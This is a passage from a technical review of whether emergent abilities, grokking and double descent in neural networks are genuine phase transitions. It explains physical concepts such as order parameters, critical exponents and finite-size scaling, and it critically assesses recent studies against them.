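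Pretraining from scratch looks more uniform. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, and only two of the 50 runs stood out, both with spikes in their training loss. The outlier test flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the average. It would miss an even split into two clusters, because every run would then be one standard deviation away, but such a split would still have widened the plotted spread. A larger limitation is that every model did no better than guessing on four of the harder benchmarks, so these models may be too small to show the abilities in dispute.

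### From a jump in training to a jump across sizes

These results suggest several ways a sudden change during training could become an emergent ability across model sizes. For example, larger models might go through the change sooner, but induction heads don't follow this pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues cite evidence that various other circuits in Pythia models don't either, appearing between 2 and 10 billion training tokens whatever the model's size.

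Larger models might also have room for skills that smaller ones never learn, as in the quantization model. Scores on a benchmark would then jump at one model size if it depends on a single skill, or on several close together in the learning order, and improve gradually if its skills are far apart. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting an ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text, though nobody has a reliable way to list the skills beforehand.

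A third way averaging can hide jumps involves chance differences between training runs. Zhao and colleagues trained their small transformers until they had converged on the training data, so the runs that failed on longer sequences had still learned the task at ordinary lengths. Larger networks were more likely to find a solution that also worked on longer sequences. Some of the failed runs might have found one after much more training, as in grokking.

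Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal that combines three signs of a discrete mechanism: a transition during training, a sharp trend across model sizes, and clusters across seeds. Most studies of emergent abilities report only the trend across model sizes.

The choice of metric also doesn't fully explain the jumps, because the addition runs still fell into separate clusters under a continuous loss. Smooth scaling laws don't rule out jumps on individual tasks either. Du and colleagues pointed out that the average loss can behave differently from the loss on one task, and the quantization model gives a mechanism for this.

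The seed experiments do support Schaeffer and colleagues' claim about predictability, at least above the minimum capacity. If the share of successful runs rises gradually, researchers could estimate it from many small models and extrapolate. Published series usually have one run per size, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a rising chance of success from a fixed threshold.

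## Whether these are phase transitions in the physicist's sense

Researchers often describe grokking, emergent abilities and sudden drops in training loss as phase transitions. In physics the term has a strict meaning, and few researchers have tested their claims against it. The best evidence concerns grokking on modular addition, but it is incomplete. Most of the 2026 studies are preprints, and some contain inconsistencies that affect their conclusions.

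### What physicists mean

When water boils at normal pressure, its density drops about 1,600-fold at 100 °C. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity someone varies, and density is the order parameter, which distinguishes liquid from vapor. Because the order parameter jumps, this is a first-order transition, and liquid and vapor can coexist at the boiling point.

As iron warms toward 770 °C, by contrast, its magnetization shrinks continuously to zero, and it stays at zero above that temperature. The magnetization curve isn't smooth at 770 °C, and random fluctuations become very large near that point. This is a second-order, or continuous, transition.

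Just below the critical temperature T_c, a magnet's magnetization is proportional to (T_c − T)^β. If the critical exponent β is 1/3, getting eight times closer to T_c halves the magnetization. Critical exponents depend on only a few general features of a system, such as its number of dimensions, so very different materials can share them. Systems with the same exponents belong to the same universality class. Some magnets are in the same class as water near 374 °C at high pressure, where liquid and vapor become indistinguishable.

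First-order transitions can also be delayed. Very pure water can stay liquid at −30 °C, although ice would be more stable, because forming an ice crystal takes energy until the crystal is large enough to grow on its own. The liquid is metastable, and it freezes when random motion carries it over this energy barrier. The state of the water therefore depends on its history as well as its temperature, an effect called hysteresis.

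Strictly, a jump or a corner exists only in an infinitely large system. The average magnetization of a finite magnet is a ratio of finite sums of smooth functions of temperature, so it is smooth. A gram of iron has about 10²² atoms, so the rounding is far too small to see.

Machine-learning researchers often use "phase change" more loosely than physicists do, for any fast change during training. Olsson and colleagues, for example, apply it to the window in which induction heads form. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats such language as only qualitative unless researchers specify an order parameter and a scaling limit, which describes how the system behaves as it grows without bound.

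Training time is also an odd control parameter. Physicists set the temperature, let the sample settle and then measure it. If supercooled water takes an hour to freeze, it still crossed the transition when it cooled below 0 °C. Likewise, a grokking curve may show a network settling late into a phase that other settings, such as the amount of data, had already determined.

### Finite-size scaling

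Researchers can't train an infinite network, but they can check whether a change sharpens as the system grows, a test called finite-size scaling. For example, mathematicians can calculate exactly how likely it is that a linear classifier with N weights can fit every example in a set of random inputs with random labels.

| Weights N | Chance of a fit at 1.8 examples per weight | At 2.0 | At 2.2 | Width of the fall from 90% to 10% |
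|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 77% | 50% | 25% | 0.72 |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% | 0.36 |
| 400 | 99.9% | 50% | 0.4% | 0.18 |

The width, measured in examples per weight, is about 3.6/√N, where N is the number of weights, so quadrupling the number of weights halves it. In the limit of infinite N, the chance drops from 100% to 0% at exactly two examples per weight. The curves for different N all cross at that point, and physicists look for such a common crossing to locate a transition.

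In a smooth crossover, the width would stop shrinking. It might go from 0.72 to 0.50 to 0.45 and then stay near 0.40 however large the classifier became. A single curve, however steep, isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

### The test on modular addition

Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, applied this test to a two-layer transformer. The control parameter was the fraction f of the addition table used for training, and the system size was the modulus p. They first trained 50 seeds for each combination of 13 primes (53 to 251) and ten fractions. They then repeated the test with six primes up to 397 and 11 closely spaced fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

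Their order parameter measures how strongly the network's internal representations concentrate in a few directions:

m = ln(share of the variance in the top five directions / share in all the others)

m is ln 9, or 2.2, when the top five directions account for 90% of the variance, and 4.6 when they account for 99%. The researchers averaged m over the last stretch of training, on inputs outside the training set.

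As p grew, the rise in m from low to high became steeper and stayed near the same fraction. To locate a transition, they computed, from the values of m across seeds,

U = 1 − (average of m⁴) / (3 × (average of m²)²)

If U depends only on (f − f_c) · p^(1/ν), where f_c is the critical fraction and ν is an exponent, then U has the same value at f_c for every p, so the curves cross there. They crossed near f = 0.39 in the first set of runs and f = 0.418 in the second, and the spread of the crossings shrank from 0.057 to 0.019.

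The researchers then tested whether the differences between seeds keep growing with p, as in a true transition, or level off, as in a crossover. They fitted the peak variance with a power law in p and with a curve that levels off, proportional to 1 − e^(−bp). The power law fit better in both sets, by 11.4 and 16.8 points on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models. Assuming each prime contributes one peak, its squared error was about 2.4 times lower in the first set and 16 times lower in the second.

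That result rules out only one kind of crossover, as Bi and colleagues acknowledge. The leveling-off curve can't grow faster than linearly in p, so it would fit the data worse than a power law even if the true peak rose steeply over the tested primes and leveled off at larger ones.

They also couldn't measure how fast the transition narrows as p grows. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which primes they compared, so doubling p might narrow the transition by a factor of anywhere from 1.4 to 8.

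The runs also did not settle whether the transition is first-order or continuous. A first-order transition should produce two clusters of seeds and a minimum of U that becomes more negative as p grows. For example, if a tenth of the seeds had a high m and the rest had m near zero, U would be 1 − 10/3, or −2.3. In the first set of runs, the minimum extrapolated to about zero for infinite p, which suggests a continuous transition. In the second, it extrapolated to −0.67, which suggests a first-order transition, but the seeds formed a single cluster.

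The test also doesn't explain why test accuracy rises so long after training accuracy in grokking. It concerns the state of the network late in training, so at best it shows a transition in whether a network reorganizes.

Every run also had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At 40% of the table, that allows more than 10,000 passes through the data for p = 53 but only about 320 for p = 397. Some of the larger networks may have had too little time to generalize, which could move or sharpen the boundary. Nanda and colleagues found that networks with a modulus of 401 generalized from only 20% of the table. Their network and training procedure were different, but the result fits poorly with a fixed boundary near 40%.

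### How a time limit can imitate a boundary

In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained a two-layer fully connected network on addition modulo 59. When they let it train freely, it grokked once its total weight norm had fallen to about 55, and this value varied by only 1 to 2% as they changed the amount of training data. Such a consistent threshold looks like the location of a phase transition.

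They then held the norm at a chosen multiple of the critical value for the rest of training.

| Multiple of the critical norm | Norm | Median steps to grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 46.4 | 1,492 |
| 1.00 | 54.6 | 4,077 |
| 1.15 | 62.8 | 13,426 |
| 1.30 | 71.0 | 27,925 |

The network grokked at every norm, so the critical value wasn't a threshold. The delay grew roughly as e^(7.6ρ), where ρ is the norm divided by the critical value, so raising the norm by a tenth of the critical value about doubled the delay. At ρ = 1.30, no seed had grokked by step 20,000, but most had by step 30,000. In an earlier report, the researchers stopped at 20,000 steps and concluded that a high norm prevents grokking.

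They also repeated the experiment with four moduli from 41 to 71. The rate in the exponent fell from 7.9 at the smallest to 7.1 at the largest, which is within the noise. If there were a phase transition in the norm, the dependence should have become steeper as the modulus grew. The moduli span less than a factor of two, so this is only mild evidence for a smooth slowdown. The effect also largely disappeared in a transformer with layer normalization, which rescales activations inside the network and is standard in language models.

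### Metastable states, noise and glass

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel proposed in 2023 that grokking in two-layer networks is a first-order transition. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarizes the theory as a competition between two minima of an effective potential, one for memorizing and one for generalizing. The network switches when the generalizing minimum becomes lower. The derivation uses a mean-field limit, a simplification in which each part of the system responds only to the average of the rest, so it may not apply to networks of ordinary size.

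Ersoy and Wiesner, who deliberately started linear networks in a state that lacked a feature, give a more explicit account of metastability. Let η be the strength of a feature in the data, s how much of it a three-layer network has learned, and β the strength of weight decay. Integrating their equation for the stationary points gives the loss

L(s) = ½(s − η)² + (3β/2) · s^(2/3)

The penalty in the second term rises very steeply near s = 0, so starting to learn the feature increases the loss at first. A network at s = 0 is therefore in a local minimum even when the learned state has a lower loss. In the experiments, networks trapped without one of two features needed about 5,500 epochs to learn it, compared with about 10 from random starting weights. Networks trapped without either feature learned them one at a time over more than 10,000 epochs.

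Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the escape to the randomness of training on small batches of examples, which plays the role of heat. The escape time τ should then follow the law for crossing an energy barrier:

ln τ = constant + (barrier height) / T, with T proportional to learning rate / batch size

Their measurements at five learning rates fit this closely (R² = 0.991), though they kept the batch size fixed.

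The paper gives two conflicting values for β, however. The text gives β as 0.32 and η as 0.8 for the missing feature. With these values, the formula puts the loss at 0.320 for the trapped state and 0.340 for the learned state, so the networks would be escaping to a state with higher loss. The learned state has the lower loss only when β is below about 0.295. A figure caption gives β as 0.03, which would make the account consistent, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

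A stronger objection is that Truong and colleagues' networks grokked even though every training step used the whole training set, which removes the randomness of small batches. Noise-driven escape therefore can't be a general explanation of grokking.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that grokking resembles the relaxation of a glass, which forms when a liquid cools too quickly to crystallize and then rearranges itself slowly. They found no entropy barrier, which is a bottleneck where few weight settings lie between memorizing and generalizing. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, the first-order account of Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel involves such a barrier.

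Bi and colleagues reply that common crossings and growing fluctuations fit a transition better than a general slowdown. Their fixed limit on training time weakens this reply. Repeating their test with several training lengths would help distinguish the two, because the critical fraction should settle as training gets longer if there is a transition, and keep moving if the networks are still relaxing slowly.

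### Avalanches and S-curves

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, claims that grokking shows self-organized criticality. The standard example is a sandpile. As grains fall on it one by one, it reaches a slope at which avalanches of all sizes occur, without anyone tuning a control parameter.

Wang created avalanches in networks with 81 to 2,001 weights by placing the weights on an artificial random graph. A weight whose gradient was among the largest 10% passed 30% of that gradient to its neighbors, which could push them over the threshold too. Across eight network sizes, the largest avalanche grew as N^D, where N is the number of weights. D was 0.90 before the network learned its task, 1.20 afterwards, and 0.99 for random gradients. Multiplying the number of weights by ten therefore made the largest avalanche about 8 times as large before learning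 and 16 times as large afterwards.

The networks trained on all four possible XOR inputs, so training and test accuracy were the same, and the curve shows a plateau and drop, not grokking. Wang acknowledges this and cites a companion study for the claim that modular addition behaves the same way. The exponent seems to change when the network learns, but that doesn't establish a critical point. Wang also notes that the avalanches at each size span too narrow a range to test reliably for a power law, the usual sign of criticality.

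Truong (2026), in *Emergence via Phase Transitions*, assigns grokking to the mean-field universality class because accuracy curves from 111 runs fit a tanh function (R² = 0.93). But (1 + tanh x)/2 equals 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), the ordinary S-curve that Davies and colleagues assumed for their patterns. Many gradual changes follow this curve, and a universality class is defined by critical exponents. Truong also links the modulus 31 to a different class because its grokking times varied about three times as much as those for 23 or 41, but under universality a detail like the modulus shouldn't matter.

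### Double descent

Model-wise double descent has a genuine singularity in at least one case, linear regression without weight decay. Suppose there are d independent Gaussian inputs, n examples, and label noise with variance σ². As d and n grow with the ratio r = d/n fixed, the noise adds to the test error

σ² r/(1 − r) if r < 1, and σ²/(r − 1) if r > 1

At r = 0.5 this is σ², at 0.9 it is 9σ², and at 0.99 it is 99σ². It becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold, r = 1, and falls back to σ² at r = 2. Here the control parameter is r, and the infinite limit is well defined.

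Any fixed amount of weight decay makes the peak finite and the curve smooth. Early stopping acts like weight decay, as Pezeshki and colleagues showed, so there is also no singularity after any finite training time. In the linear theory, epoch-wise double descent is a sum of smooth curves and involves no phase transition.

Truong and colleagues write that double descent in a linear model belongs to a different universality class from grokking. They describe this double descent as a saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state and an unstable one merge and vanish. A system just past the bifurcation moves very slowly. If its speed is ds/dt = ε + s², where ε is the distance past the bifurcation, it takes a time π/√ε to get through, which doubles when ε is four times smaller. They contrast this exponent of 1/2 with the much steeper growth of the grokking delay.

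The claim that grokking and double descent belong to separate classes is weak. The paper gives no derivation or data for double descent, and its discussion section does not assert separate classes. In its experiments, the grokking delay grows exponentially but stays finite at every norm tested, so there is no critical exponent to compare with 1/2. A saddle-node bifurcation doesn't distinguish the two phenomena either, because Ersoy and Wiesner find one in their model of grokking, at β of about 0.35.

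### "Phase" in singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, uses "phase" more precisely than most work on training curves. A phase is a region of possible weight settings, and phases differ in their degeneracy, which reflects how freely the weights can change without affecting the predictions. The theory concerns Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. After n examples, the region with the lowest value of

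nL + λ ln n

holds most of the probability. L is the loss of the region's best setting, and λ, the learning coefficient, is smaller for more degenerate regions.

A degenerate region with a higher loss can therefore be more probable than a region with a lower loss when data are scarce, but less probable when they are plentiful. Suppose the second region has a loss lower by 0.01 and a λ higher by 5. The two are equally probable at about 4,170 examples. At 3,500 the first is about 330 times as probable, and at 5,000 the second is about 1,650 times as probable. This resembles a first-order transition, with the number of examples as the control parameter.

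Hoogland and colleagues (2024) applied these ideas to small transformers and used estimates of the learning coefficient to divide training into stages. Gradient descent follows a single network and doesn't sample from the Bayesian distribution, so the theory doesn't guarantee that a training run will move to a new region when the Bayesian probability does. The stages also occur over training time, and dividing a run into stages isn't a finite-size test.

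### Language models and scale

Hong and Hong claim to have found a phase transition in a language model with only 3.6 million parameters. They trained it with five random seeds to predict the next character in Shakespeare's writing. Between roughly steps 200 and 400, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspellings peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed no similarly abrupt change.

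Their main order parameter is the variance of a word count divided by its mean, over windows of 21 words. They expect a value of 1 for random, independent events. The value for correct words fell from near 1 to well below it, while the value for incorrect words did the opposite. They interpret this as a reorganization of the model's language.

A gradual improvement in spelling would produce the same flip without any reorganization. If each word is correct independently with probability q, the ratio is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the first ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.2 and the second rises from 0.1 to 0.8. The study also used only one model size, so it can't show whether the change sharpens with size.

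Emergent abilities across model sizes raise a more basic problem. In a magnet, temperature and the number of atoms are separate, so a physicist can fix the temperature and let the number of atoms grow. On a plot of emergent abilities, model size is both the control parameter and the obvious measure of system size, so there is no second quantity to increase to see whether the curve sharpens.

Bi and colleagues go further and rule out width, depth and parameter count as size variables, because changing them changes the kind of model. That seems too strong, since the linear classifier has a true transition with its number of weights as the system size. The number of weights can play this role because the control parameter is a ratio, examples per weight, that can stay fixed as the classifier grows. Researchers could similarly increase a language model's parameters and training data together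 at several fixed ratios.

Another option is to treat task length as the system size. Under the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues used as an illustration, longer answers shift the exact-match curve without making it steeper, so a jump in exact-match accuracy would be a smooth crossover.

Pretraining loss could also serve as the control parameter, with the number of parameters as the system size. Du and colleagues compared three model sizes, which scored about the same at the same loss, so the bend in their curves didn't noticeably sharpen with size. That also suggests a crossover, although three sizes and a few benchmarks are little evidence.

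The addition runs of Zhao and colleagues are a better candidate for a first-order transition, because at some model sizes the seeds split into a group that fails and a group that succeeds, much as liquid and vapor coexist at the boiling point. The finite-size test would be to lengthen the sums and check whether the range of model sizes with mixed outcomes shrinks.
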